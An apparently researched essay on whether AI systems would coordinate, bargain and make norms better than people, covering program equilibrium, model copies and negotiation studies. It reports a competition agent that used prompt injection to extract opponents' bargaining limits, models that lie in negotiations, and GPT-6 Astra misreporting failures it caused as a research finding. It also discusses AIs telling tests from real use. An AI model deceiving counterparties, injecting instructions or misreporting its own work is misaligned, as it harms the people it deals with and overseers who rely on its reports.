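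Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when "defect unless proof of cooperation" meets "cooperate unless proof of defection", a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into another proof of the same length. So the two programs must make opposite choices. The first program never cooperates with one that defects, so it must defect while the second cooperates. The proof checker Lean confirmed the result, using code written mostly by language models.

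Other pairings remain unsolved. Their outcomes depend on proving that another program's search will find nothing, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the same length limit as the search. Human lawyers and diplomats also struggle to predict how complicated rules will interact, but here the difficulty arises with programs only a few lines long.

### Cooperation by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a much simpler program that needs no logic. With a small probability, it cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent acts against it and copies that action.

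The small probability prevents an endless loop. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. If the probability is 5 percent, every simulation has a 5 percent chance of ending the chain by cooperating, so the chain ends after 19 nested simulations on average. The program one level up then copies that cooperation, as does each program above it, so both players always cooperate. A program that always defects gets 5 in the 5 percent of cases where its opponent cooperates outright and 1 in the rest. Its average is 1.2, far less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a well-known strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

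This method works even on programs nobody understands, as long as one can run them. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, explain that it fails with three or more players. With three, each program has two others to simulate, so if it has a 5 percent chance of skipping simulation, each run starts 1.9 more runs on average, and the process may never end. Simulating just one of the others, picked at random, doesn't always help, because a player who sees another defect can't tell whether that player defected first or was punishing somebody else.

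Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs access to the same random numbers, which determine in advance how deep the simulations go. Their programs can then sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the others could limit it to. Without a shared source of random numbers, simulation can't sustain all of the outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can. This matters for norms and governments because they involve groups, while the simple version works only for pairs, and extending it to larger groups requires a source of random numbers that everyone accepts.

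### Which deal?

Tennenholtz's main theorem is that, in any game, a program equilibrium exists for every achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the others did their worst. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1. Because many different outcomes can meet this condition, readable code alone doesn't settle which one the players will reach.

An equal deal is only one possibility. Suppose A always cooperates while B cooperates half the time. A then gets 1.5 on average and B gets 4. If both players submit a program that carries out this deal and defects against any other program, neither can gain by switching, since anyone who switches gets at most 1. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that strategies from different equilibria typically don't cooperate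 with each other. If A submits the program for the equal deal and B submits the one for the unequal deal, both programs defect and each player gets 1.

Readable code therefore solves the commitment problem but leaves the players to bargain over which program to use. It could even make bargaining harsher. If B publishes the lopsided program first and can't withdraw it, A does best to accept 1.5, because it would otherwise get 1. Each side has a reason to commit early, and if both rush to commit before seeing the other's choice, they may lock in incompatible demands. Human negotiators also try to bind themselves to their demands, but they can usually find a way to back down.

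There is some evidence that programs end up cooperating anyway. Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs that could fully read each other and simulated populations in which the more successful ones became more common. Mutual defection was still a possible equilibrium, but every population they tried ended up cooperating fully. Some ended with only the "defect unless proof of cooperation" program, and most with a mixture of that and friendlier ones. But none of the eight programs holds out for an unequal deal, so the simulations test whether programs come to cooperate, not how they would divide the gains.

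### Can anyone read a neural network?

Programs a few lines long are very different from today's AI systems, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped invent FairBot, doubts that reading code will matter much at first. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he expected early AIs to be so messy that they could learn about each other only by looking at behaviour, with the same kinds of tools and reasoning that people use. He was replying to Yudkowsky, another of FairBot's inventors, and complained that Yudkowsky asserts without argument that long-run considerations will matter soon.

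Cooper and colleagues likewise think that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Critch and colleagues are more hopeful in principle. They think the results don't depend on rigid logic and should carry over to any reasoner that can derive beliefs from other beliefs and think about how much effort such derivations take. They also have a version with probabilities, in which a program cooperates 90 percent of the time if it can prove that its opponent is at least 90 percent likely to cooperate. Two of these programs cooperate with each other at least 80 percent of the time. But even this program needs a proof about its opponent, and nobody can yet supply one for a large network's behaviour in general.

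If Christiano is right, the AIs can only test each other. Duclaux and colleagues proved that this fails when both players can change what they will do without changing anything the other can observe. The only stable outcomes in which players don't randomise are then those of the ordinary game, and in the prisoner's dilemma both defect. Tests on sample situations therefore deter cheating only if the AI taking them can't tell a test from the real thing. Human evaluators already have the same problem with AIs.

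Partial information about an opponent can be enough for cooperation. In further simulations with the same eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information each program had about its opponent's identity, from none to complete. They also varied how likely the opponent had to be a suitable partner before a program cooperated.

| How sure a program must be before it cooperates | Share of the uncertainty that must go before full cooperation is stable |
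|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% |

These figures are for information about how the opponent behaves. At the 80 percent setting, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47 percent of the uncertainty, but every simulated population cooperated fully when it removed 48 percent. The exact thresholds are specific to this small set of programs, and we can infer little about neural networks from them. But the sudden jump suggests that groups of AIs could go from no trust to full trust after a modest improvement in methods for understanding each other, so past failures to cooperate would be a poor guide to whether they will cooperate later.

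Even if AIs could read each other's code perfectly, they would still have to prove that the code they show is the code they run. This problem doesn't arise in Tennenholtz's game, because one computer runs whatever the players submit. Two AIs on their owners' separate servers have no such computer, so either could show a harmless network and run another, or run the one it showed with different instructions. In a 2008 message, Dai expected this proof to be hard, which was part of the reason for building a new AI together instead. Otherwise the AIs need a machine they both trust, an inspector, or tamper-proof hardware. These may cost less than courts and police, but they do the same job, and somebody has to own and guard them.

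An AI that nobody can read could partly get around this by writing a short program that everyone can read and giving that program control of whatever is at stake. Smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, work this way. They suit deals about money or computing time much better than promises of honest effort, because a program can hold back a payment but can't easily check whether somebody tried hard. People can use smart contracts too, and Critch and colleagues also had human institutions in mind, such as companies that read each other's bylaws. AIs would still have an edge if they could write and check such programs faster than people, and researchers can test today whether they can.

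### Language models that read and write strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well language models read code. They gave the models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as above, and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperates.

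The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed the comments and replaced the strategies' names. It was right 84 percent of the time when they scrambled every name in the code, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by their labels. Much stronger models have come out since. But predicting what a strategy does against an unconditional cooperator is far easier than predicting what it does against a program that also reads the strategy's code. An error rate of 12 percent would also be dangerous in a single high-stakes meeting.

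In the next experiment, two AI agents each wrote a strategy as a Python program. The programs played ten rounds, and then the agents could read each other's code and write new versions. This happened ten times in every run. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped.

The agents' instructions affected the code they wrote. Agents allowed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints. Honest agents relied heavily on countermeasures and accounted for most of the direct imitation. But the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents in either the prisoner's dilemma or a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid. Visible code seems to reduce the gains from deception, as the theory would suggest, but without a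 matching experiment with hidden code, it is hard to know how much of this was due to visibility. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention an earlier experiment in which agents trained by trial and error could see each other's inner workings and still did not settle on cooperation.

All the agents in these games were copies of the same model, Kimi K2, but they still wrote programs to exploit each other when their instructions called for it.

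### What copies share

People who expect AIs to coordinate well often base this more on copying than on code-reading. A company can run millions of copies of a successful model, all with the same weights, the numbers that training produced. Some people on LessWrong conclude that it makes more sense to treat these copies as a single agent than to treat a nation as one.

The argument that copies can coordinate well is strong for conventions. If two copies have to choose the same meeting place without talking, their shared associations will probably lead them to the same answer. People do this too, but they depend on a shared culture and often guess wrong. A developer can also teach every copy a new convention at once by changing the weights, whereas a country that switches to driving on the other side of the road has to reach every driver.

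Being identical is less useful when copies need to do different things. If two identical agents see two jobs and both take the more urgent one, they get in each other's way, and more thinking won't help if they both reason the same way. They need some difference between them, such as a number for each agent and a rule that the lower number chooses first. Someone has to set this up, though it is easy to do. Copies also tend to share mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence that they are right.

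### Would a copy cooperate with itself?

Cooperation is harder when interests conflict. Douglas Hofstadter gave the name "superrationality" to a 1960s argument that two players who reason identically will make the same decision. They will either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each, so both should cooperate.

The players don't have to be exactly alike. Suppose a player expects the other to make the same choice with probability p, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is then worth 3p on average, while defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better if p is above 5/7, about 71 percent.

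Philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning. It is sound under evidential decision theory, which treats a player's own choice as evidence about what the other will do. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice causes. One copy's cooperation doesn't cause the other to cooperate, so under this theory a player should defect even against a perfect copy. So whether copies would trust each other depends partly on which kind of reasoning they learned in training.

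*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests this on language models. Pairs of agents typically defect in games like the prisoner's dilemma, but telling them how similar they are can induce them to cooperate. So some models act on superrational reasoning, or something that looks like it, once they have this information. People mostly lack this route to cooperation, since nobody can measure how similarly two strangers will decide. But it requires a trustworthy measure of similarity, because an agent that could fake a high score would get others to cooperate, then defect and collect 5 from each of them.

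The reasoning is harder to apply when copies have different owners. Two copies of one model might negotiate a supply contract, one for the buyer and one for the seller. They have the same weights but different instructions and private information, and opposite interests in the price. Even a shared goal, such as "get the best deal for my client", sets them against each other because "my client" refers to a different party for each copy.

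Owners also have good reason to prevent copies from favouring each other. As Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out, an agent negotiating a contract shouldn't accept an even split if a better deal is available. A buyer who learned that their purchasing agent accepted worse terms from sellers running the same model would switch to another agent. Competition between developers would therefore tend to remove this kind of cooperation, though it could survive where customers couldn't detect it or where both owners gained from it.

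In the 2023 LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo imagined AI as a scan of John von Neumann's brain, running as billions of copies that do various jobs for people around the world. Kokotajlo wasn't sure what would happen if the copies decided that it would be better if they were in charge. The reply was that the copies probably wouldn't decide anything collectively, because cooperating is not trivial even with a near-copy of yourself. On this view, most copies would end up working for the people who had created them or the people they worked with most closely.

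The reply is plausible for copies of a human. Each would care about its own survival and status, and after a year in different jobs they would have different friends and loyalties. But they would begin with the same memories and political opinions, and could guess one another's thoughts far better than members of any human conspiracy can. A few thousand of them with a common grievance might organise very quickly, even if the billions of copies never did so together.

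It is unclear how much of this applies to language models, because nobody knows whether they have lasting interests apart from their instructions. If they don't, their instructions determine whether copies come into conflict.

Copies have one advantage that doesn't depend on their goals. An agent can predict what its copy will do by running itself on the copy's instructions, which is the kind of simulation that Oesterheld's program requires. It would not need a theory of how neural networks work or access to a rival's weights. But it would need the copy's full instructions and memory, which may include information the copy can't reveal. A buyer's agent, for example, can hardly show the seller the highest price it is allowed to pay.

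## Would training on human data hold AIs to human level?

Merging, copying and reading each other's code would help AIs carry out an arrangement they had already agreed on. Finding a good arrangement and getting others to accept it also takes social skill, and today's language models learn most of theirs from human writing. If training on that writing limits them to roughly human skill, groups of AIs might have much the same quarrels and clumsy institutions that people have.

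In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Its knowledge of haggling, apologising or drafting a constitution comes from records of people doing these things, often badly, as in strikes that both sides lost and peace treaties that led to the next war. The records contain nothing from a society that governs itself much better than any human one, because no such society has existed. A model that learned from them should therefore bargain like a well-read person, and a group of such models should govern itself about as well as a group of well-read people.

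The written record may even make people look worse at cooperating than they are. Novels depend on conflict and newspapers report disputes, while an irrigation cooperative that runs smoothly for a century generates little writing. Byrnes notes in *Foom & Doom 2* that a lot of the training data is fiction.

Byrnes also estimates that roughly 99 percent of the explanation for a current language model's skilful output is that people would write the same thing in similar circumstances. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* takes a related view from social science, grouping these models with writing, print, markets and state bureaucracies as technologies that let people reach and rearrange information that other people created. But markets and bureaucracies greatly increased the scale on which people could coordinate, so a technology that only rearranges human information could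 still help people coordinate much better.

The blogger Peter McCluskey reached a similar forecast in 2022 for almost the opposite reason. He thought that AIs of roughly human intelligence were unlikely to cooperate so closely that they shared a single utility function. Evolution selected people heavily for the ability to model other people, and he expected developers to select AIs for other things. This reason is weaker for language models, because predicting human writing gives them a huge amount of practice at modelling people. McCluskey also only partly supports the human-level view, because he expected AIs to have better tools for cooperation than people and probably to cooperate more with each other than with humans.

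The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the records show nothing better. They describe only human institutions, but the best of these are far above average. The records include Ostrom's case studies of well-run fisheries and canals, along with her design principles. An AI that reliably applied those principles would already do better than most human groups, which have never heard of them.

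### Predicting people can be harder than being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued against the idea that training on human text limits AIs to human level. He argued that predicting a text can require much more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two large prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Its author only had to multiply, but to predict the primes from their product, a model has to factor it, which is far harder. Scientists writing up an experiment only need to report what happened, while a model predicting their results section has to work out what would happen. Similarly, people make mistakes without trying, but a model needs a good understanding of a person to predict which mistake they will make.

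The same applies to records of people dealing with each other. In a pay dispute, each negotiator knows their own limit and has to guess the other side's. A model predicting the transcript will do better if it can infer both limits from what the negotiators say. Training therefore pushes it towards understanding the dispute better than either negotiator does.

Yudkowsky also called the training task "harder than being an actual human". Critics on LessWrong objected that being a human is open-ended too, because smarter people do better at it and nobody does it perfectly. A defender made the narrower argument that the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. That is right, but it doesn't show how far any real model will get. For example, the list of primes rewards factoring without limit, but Yudkowsky took it as obvious that GPT models would not learn to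 factor large numbers from it.

Byrnes has a different objection, to Yudkowsky's comparison of a language model to an actress who can play a foolish character without being foolish. He thinks the comparison relies too much on how people predict things, since a person can expect something and then decide separately what to do about it. A model in pretraining doesn't make that separate decision, because the word it predicts is also the word it writes. So the better it understands a botched negotiation, the more closely it will repeat the same mistakes in the next one.

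If both are right, pretraining could produce a model that understands bargaining better than humans do but bargains only about as well as they do. The model would need something else to make use of that understanding, such as good instructions, a better way of choosing among its possible outputs, or further training.

### Averaging out mistakes

A better way of choosing outputs can take a model past the people it learned from, for the same reason that a jury can be wiser than its members. Suppose five judges each get a yes-or-no question right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

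- exactly three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 34.6 percent
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 25.9 percent
- all five right: 0.6⁵ = 7.8 percent

That adds up to 68 percent, 8 points better than any single judge. If the judges always make the same errors, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time, however many of them vote. And if each judge is wrong more often than right, the majority is right less often than a single judge.

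| | One judge | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 60% of the time, independent errors | 60% | 68% | 98% |
| Each right 60% of the time, identical errors | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Each right 40% of the time, independent errors | 40% | 32% | 2% |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found this effect in chess. They trained small models on the moves and results of online games between players below a certain rating, without giving the models the rules. Each model assigns a probability to every possible next move. If it picks moves in proportion to those probabilities, it blunders about as often as the players it learned from, and Zhang and colleagues proved that in their simplified setting it can't beat the best of them. If it nearly always picks the most probable move, its choice is in effect a vote among all those players.

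With this setting, two models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, probably those where a weak player is likely to blunder. But a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because better players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer differing errors to cancel out. They also warn that their result is only about removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

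Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea on invented facts. They simulated experts with partly false beliefs and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each knew only 20 percent of the facts, the model still answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly. The right answer was usually the most common one because each question had many possible answers. Roughly 20 experts gave the right answer, and the other 80 were spread across the wrong ones. Voting would fail on yes-or-no questions, where those 80 would all give the same wrong answer.

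Abreu and colleagues point out that real people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, so a vote is unreliable. They describe two other ways for a model to outperform its sources. It can learn from the people who know the subject, if people write more about what they understand. It can also combine facts that no single source contained in full.

Some human failures in bargaining vary from person to person, like the blunders of weak chess players. One person loses their temper, another forgets a promise, and a third misreads an offer. A model that gave the most typical sensible reply would avoid most of these mistakes, which could matter a lot in a long negotiation where one mistake can wreck the deal. But it would repeat the failures that nearly everyone shares, such as seeing one's own side as the fair one.

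Averaging doesn't help in writing rules for a group. A closed season may work in one fishery and assigned fishing spots in another, but an average of the two isn't a rule. Selecting and combining look more promising. A model could combine monitoring methods from irrigation with secure record-keeping from cryptography, even if no person had studied both. Human data alone could therefore make an AI better at designing institutions than any one person. Such data would help less with problems that nobody has solved.

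### Rewards that a program can check

After pretraining a model to imitate human text, developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. For mathematics and programming, they can often use a program to check whether the answer is right, an approach called verifiable rewards. The model can then find methods that no human text contains, because its reward doesn't depend on whether a person would have written the same thing.

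In 2025 Byrnes still thought that this stage mostly selected among patterns the model had already picked up from people. He illustrated it with admittedly invented numbers for the chance that a model gives a correct answer to a difficult proof question:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI ratings | 1% |
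| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 30% |

By this count, pretraining supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten. But the last step matters more than the count suggests, because raising a model's success rate from 0.1 percent to 30 percent turns it from mostly useless to useful. Byrnes also warned that the picture could change if developers scaled up this kind of training. During 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so in mathematics AI isn't limited to what humans have already done.

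Mathematics is unusually well suited to this method because problems are plentiful and a proof checker such as Lean can determine quickly, and with little compute, whether a proof is correct. Simple social games have the same advantages. For example, a program could score millions of rounds of the public goods game.

The difficulty is deciding whose tokens to count. If each agent's reward is its own earnings, training favours keeping the tokens, and some reasoning models do free-ride in games like this. Rewarding the group's total would remove the dilemma and any need for norms. To teach norm-making, developers would have to reward something closer to how well a group's rules hold up among members who want different things. They could let some agents write the rules, then add others that earn rewards by exploiting those rules. A program could score that too, but rules that survive simulated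 cheats might still fail against real ones.

Real institutions are much harder to score. It can take decades to find out whether a constitution works, nobody can rerun the country with a different one, and the citizens may disagree about what counts as working. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argues that people's behaviour and beliefs keep changing norms, and that any attempt to write existing human norms into AI systems will almost surely fail. If norms do keep changing, a fixed scoring program would soon reward outdated ones.

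Some parts of institution design can be checked, however. Economists prove theorems about which auction rules make honest bidding the best strategy, and lawyers look for loopholes in contracts. An AI that is superhuman at mathematics could probably prove such theorems far better than people, and might be better at finding loopholes when a contract is precise enough to treat as a program. Getting people or other AIs to accept the result would be a separate problem.

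### Work that needs judgement

Recent tests show a similar divide between tasks that a program can grade and tasks that need human judgement. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a new record on the mathematics part of an index of AI ability, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. AI has also improved rapidly at games with a clear winner. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models went in six months from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its base difficulty.

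Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded them as it would grade an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models averaged 65 percent. They did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at work that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output length so low that 22 percent of runs could not return any answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

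*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that newer models still didn't meet the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score nearly the same on Epoch's index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

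None of these tasks involved bargaining or making rules for a group, so this evidence is indirect. It suggests that ability in mathematics doesn't automatically bring equally good judgement, and that current models may not even reach human level on some kinds of work. But the best average rose by 17 points in about a month, so if the two rounds are comparable, the shortfall may not last long.

Having a score to aim at isn't always enough either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents could measure their progress and ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best got only 15 percent of the human researchers' improvement. A new form of government would be much more expensive to try out than a new training method.

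### The Diplomacy agents

The board game Diplomacy gives a more direct test, because it combines strategy with negotiation. Seven players represent European powers before the First World War. They talk in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing makes them keep their promises. A player can hardly make progress without help, but allies often betray each other.

Researchers at Meta first trained an agent called DORA without human data, using only self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. But in the full game without talking, it did poorly among human players and among agents that had learned from human games.

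The difference comes from the number of players. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that does well enough against a perfect opponent will do at least as well against anyone else. With seven players, success depends on who supports whom and which moves players see as friendly or hostile. Many sets of expectations can be stable, and DORA had learned a set that people don't use.

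Meta then combined human data with planning in its agent CICERO, which learned from about 40,000 human games that included the players' messages. Each turn, it predicted what everyone would do, searched for a better move without straying too far from how people play, and wrote messages that fitted its plan. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of players with more than one game.

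Training on human data did not hold CICERO to the level of an average player, but its advantage seems to have come mainly from planning, which could optimize for the game's score. When Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games in 2024, CICERO consistently outplayed people through strategy but was weak at deception and persuasion. Its language model was also tiny by today's standards, so these results are weak evidence of how persuasive a current model would be.

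DORA needed human data to coordinate with people, but its failure doesn't prove that AIs need human data to coordinate with each other. Copies of DORA had learned to play with each other, and a society of only AIs could in principle develop its own conventions in the same way. People might then have as much trouble following those conventions as DORA had with human ones.

Language models start with many human conventions. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares more than 20 models with people in games where players try to coordinate without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better, though they failed in some cases. But two models that each coordinate well with copies of themselves may fail to coordinate with each other if they default to different answers.

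### Human-level members, better groups

Even if each AI negotiated only as well as a person, a group of AIs could still coordinate better than a group of people. A commenter replied to Byrnes that most people don't understand economics, which makes public policy much worse than the best available ideas. AIs could all be about as capable as the smartest humans, so they wouldn't have to persuade a less capable majority. This is a good argument about policies that fail because voters misunderstand them, but it is weaker for conflicts of interest, since economists also fight over grant money.

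AIs' speed could matter more than whether their understanding exceeds human level. Christiano suggests in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that AIs may learn much of how to think by predicting people. He expects them to transform the world through their speed and low cost, well before they need superhuman understanding of most of it.

Suppose 1,000 people want to agree on a set of rules, and each wants to talk to every other member for half an hour. If everyone is always in a conversation, this takes 999 rounds, or about 500 hours, which is more than twelve working weeks. People elect representatives or appoint managers instead, and then have to worry about whether those people serve them faithfully. AIs that talked 60 times as fast could finish all the conversations in a little over eight hours, so they could do without some of the layers of government that people need, even if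 their conversations were no better than people's.

Fast negotiation would also make small deals worthwhile. McCluskey gives the example of wanting to use a copyrighted picture in a blog post but giving up because it takes too long to ask permission and agree on a price. Two AIs with a standard procedure could settle it in seconds. Speed helps much less when a group has to wait for the outside world. For example, if a fishing rule takes five years to show its effect on the fish, AIs would also have to wait five years to see whether it worked.

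Memory would help with enforcement. An agent that kept a complete record of past dealings could recognise a repeat offender however many cases it had handled, and could share the record with every other member. This would make Ostrom's principles of monitoring and gradually rising penalties easier to apply. But a good memory also makes grudges last longer, and an agent that can change its identity can escape its record.

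AIs could try more ideas than humans because there could be more of them. If one attempt at designing a rule has a 5 percent chance of producing a good one, 50 independent attempts have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one. But attempts by copies of one model aren't independent. Somebody also has to recognise the good rule among the failures. Hong found that models preferred their own work to better human work, which suggests they might be bad at this.

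Adding agents can make a group perform worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports on CooperBench, a study in which two models working together on programming tasks did worse than one working alone. Poor coordination outweighed the benefit of the second agent's computing power.

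## Do AI systems debate and negotiate better than people?

Negotiation is one of the easier kinds of coordination to test, because a researcher can give two sides private goals, let them talk, and count what each ends up with. Some experiments also had people play the same game, which gives a human baseline.

The research covers three different skills: persuading people, helping people agree with one another, and reaching agreements with other AIs. Only the third is directly relevant to the claim that AIs would coordinate better among themselves, and success at one skill is weak evidence of success at the others. A model that is good at persuading people might still fail to reach an agreement with a copy of itself if neither will compromise. A mediator with nothing at stake has no reason to bluff, so mediating well is weak evidence that a model would negotiate honestly when it has something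 to gain.

### Creating value

Negotiation researchers distinguish creating value from claiming it. Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to A and $0.90 to B, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. If A swaps a blue chip for one of B's green ones, A gains $0.30 and B gains $0.40. The swap creates $0.70 of value, and a different price would only change how A and B split it.

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, studied such swaps in a game. Three players start with ten chips of each colour, know only their own valuations, and take turns proposing trades. First 216 people played for real money, then groups of AI agents played from the same starting positions. With three colours, people achieved 59 percent of the gains available to a planner who knew everyone's valuations. The better of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o,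 achieved about 62 percent.

Those models date from 2024, so the tie is out of date. The difference in how the two groups traded is a more lasting result. GPT-4o offered cautious trades that left a lot for the other side, and the other agents usually accepted. People proposed trades that looked fair and got more refusals. A conventional program written for this one game beat both, with 74 to 80 percent. It used each refusal to rule out possible valuations, then asked for as much as it estimated it could get.

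Later models have overtaken people on at least one test of this kind. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a job negotiation from a business school course. The two sides must settle several terms that they care about to different degrees, so both can gain by trading concessions. Each side knows only its own scoring table and fallback. The human baseline is 23 pairs of students who had just finished the course, and each model negotiated 20 times against another instance of itself.

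| Who negotiated | Share of possible joint value | With planning software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Student pairs | 87.4% | – |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

The students failed to capture 12.6 percent of the possible value, and GPT-5 failed to capture 4 percent. Without the planning software, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also did significantly better than the students, and several models did significantly worse. The software makes a model keep track of what the other side seems to want and set goals for each round. With it, no model did significantly worse than the students. Claude Opus 4.5 gained ten points from these instructions, which are essentially reminders. That fits the idea that a model can understand bargaining better than its own bargaining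 shows.

This is good evidence that AIs can strike better deals with each other than trained people do, even when their interests partly conflict, but it comes from one scenario with two parties. Zhu and colleagues also started with 326 models and dropped those that couldn't complete this negotiation, so the results cover only the stronger models. Exact scoring tables also favour whoever is good at arithmetic, and people negotiating a real job rarely know to the dollar what a later start date is worth to them. In a wider set of negotiations, GPT-5.2 always calculated correctly, whereas GPT-4.1 did so only 5 percent of the time.

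### Claiming a larger share

The same researchers had GPT-5 negotiate against students. In 68 sessions of haggling over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the gains, though some of its lead may come from always being the buyer. In 40 sessions of a job negotiation with balanced roles, the students got 53.8 percent, a lead small enough to be due to chance. Their instructors had coached them in this kind of bargaining just beforehand. GPT-5 was about level with trained students on a complicated deal and probably ahead of them at simple haggling.

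*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) is much less favorable to AI negotiators. People consistently settled at $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits. AI buyers opened at the lowest price the seller could accept, and AI sellers often revealed their own limit early, against instructions. According to the paper's abstract, negotiating ability doesn't improve with better models. But its results cover only small OpenAI models, and the range from 75 to 96 percent in the table above is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Aghazada et al., 2026) also says that language models struggle with bargaining, but reports large improvements from feedback and further training.

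Some of the models' success involves lying. In negotiations between different models, the lie rate was about 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 percent for GPT-5.2 and 11 percent for Grok 4, according to an AI judge that Zhu and colleagues checked against human ratings. Agents that lied more than their opponent tended to get a slightly larger share, by about 2 percentage points for a typical gap in lying between two agents. Models often lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate rose from 23 percent to 50 percent, perhaps because a made-up rival offer is hard to check.

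It is unclear whether agents reach more deals than people. About 92 percent of the sessions between students and GPT-5 ended in a deal, and in matches between models the rate ranged from 79 to 96.5 percent, depending on the model. There is no comparable rate for pairs of people in either case.

### The MIT competition

In the largest negotiation experiment, AI agents negotiated only with each other. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues invited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for the agents. Every agent then negotiated with every other one over the price of a chair or the terms of a rental or a job, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. The design followed the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s, where tit for tat beat more elaborate strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

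Warm agents, whose instructions stressed friendliness and empathy, earned more on average than others, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. Warm agents earned less per deal but made more deals. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they more often failed to reach one. For example, suppose a tough agent earns 60 points per deal but closes half its negotiations, while a friendly one earns 45 and closes 80 percent. The tough agent would average 30 points per negotiation and the friendly one 36.

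The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding text in its messages that the other AI mistook for instructions. It got opponents to reveal their bargaining positions, then answered any worse offer by asking, "How am I supposed to do that?" Opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 4 percent for satisfaction. People can be gullible too, but a human negotiator doesn't reveal their limit just because the other side writes a letter ordering them to. An AI society would have to solve this problem before its members could safely talk to strangers.

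The best all-round agent reasoned at length before it started talking about its priorities, its walk-away price and what the other side probably wanted, and it had safeguards to keep opponents from reading this reasoning. It closed 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked near the top for value created, value claimed and opponents' satisfaction. Negotiation teachers have recommended this kind of preparation for decades, but people often skip it because it is tedious.

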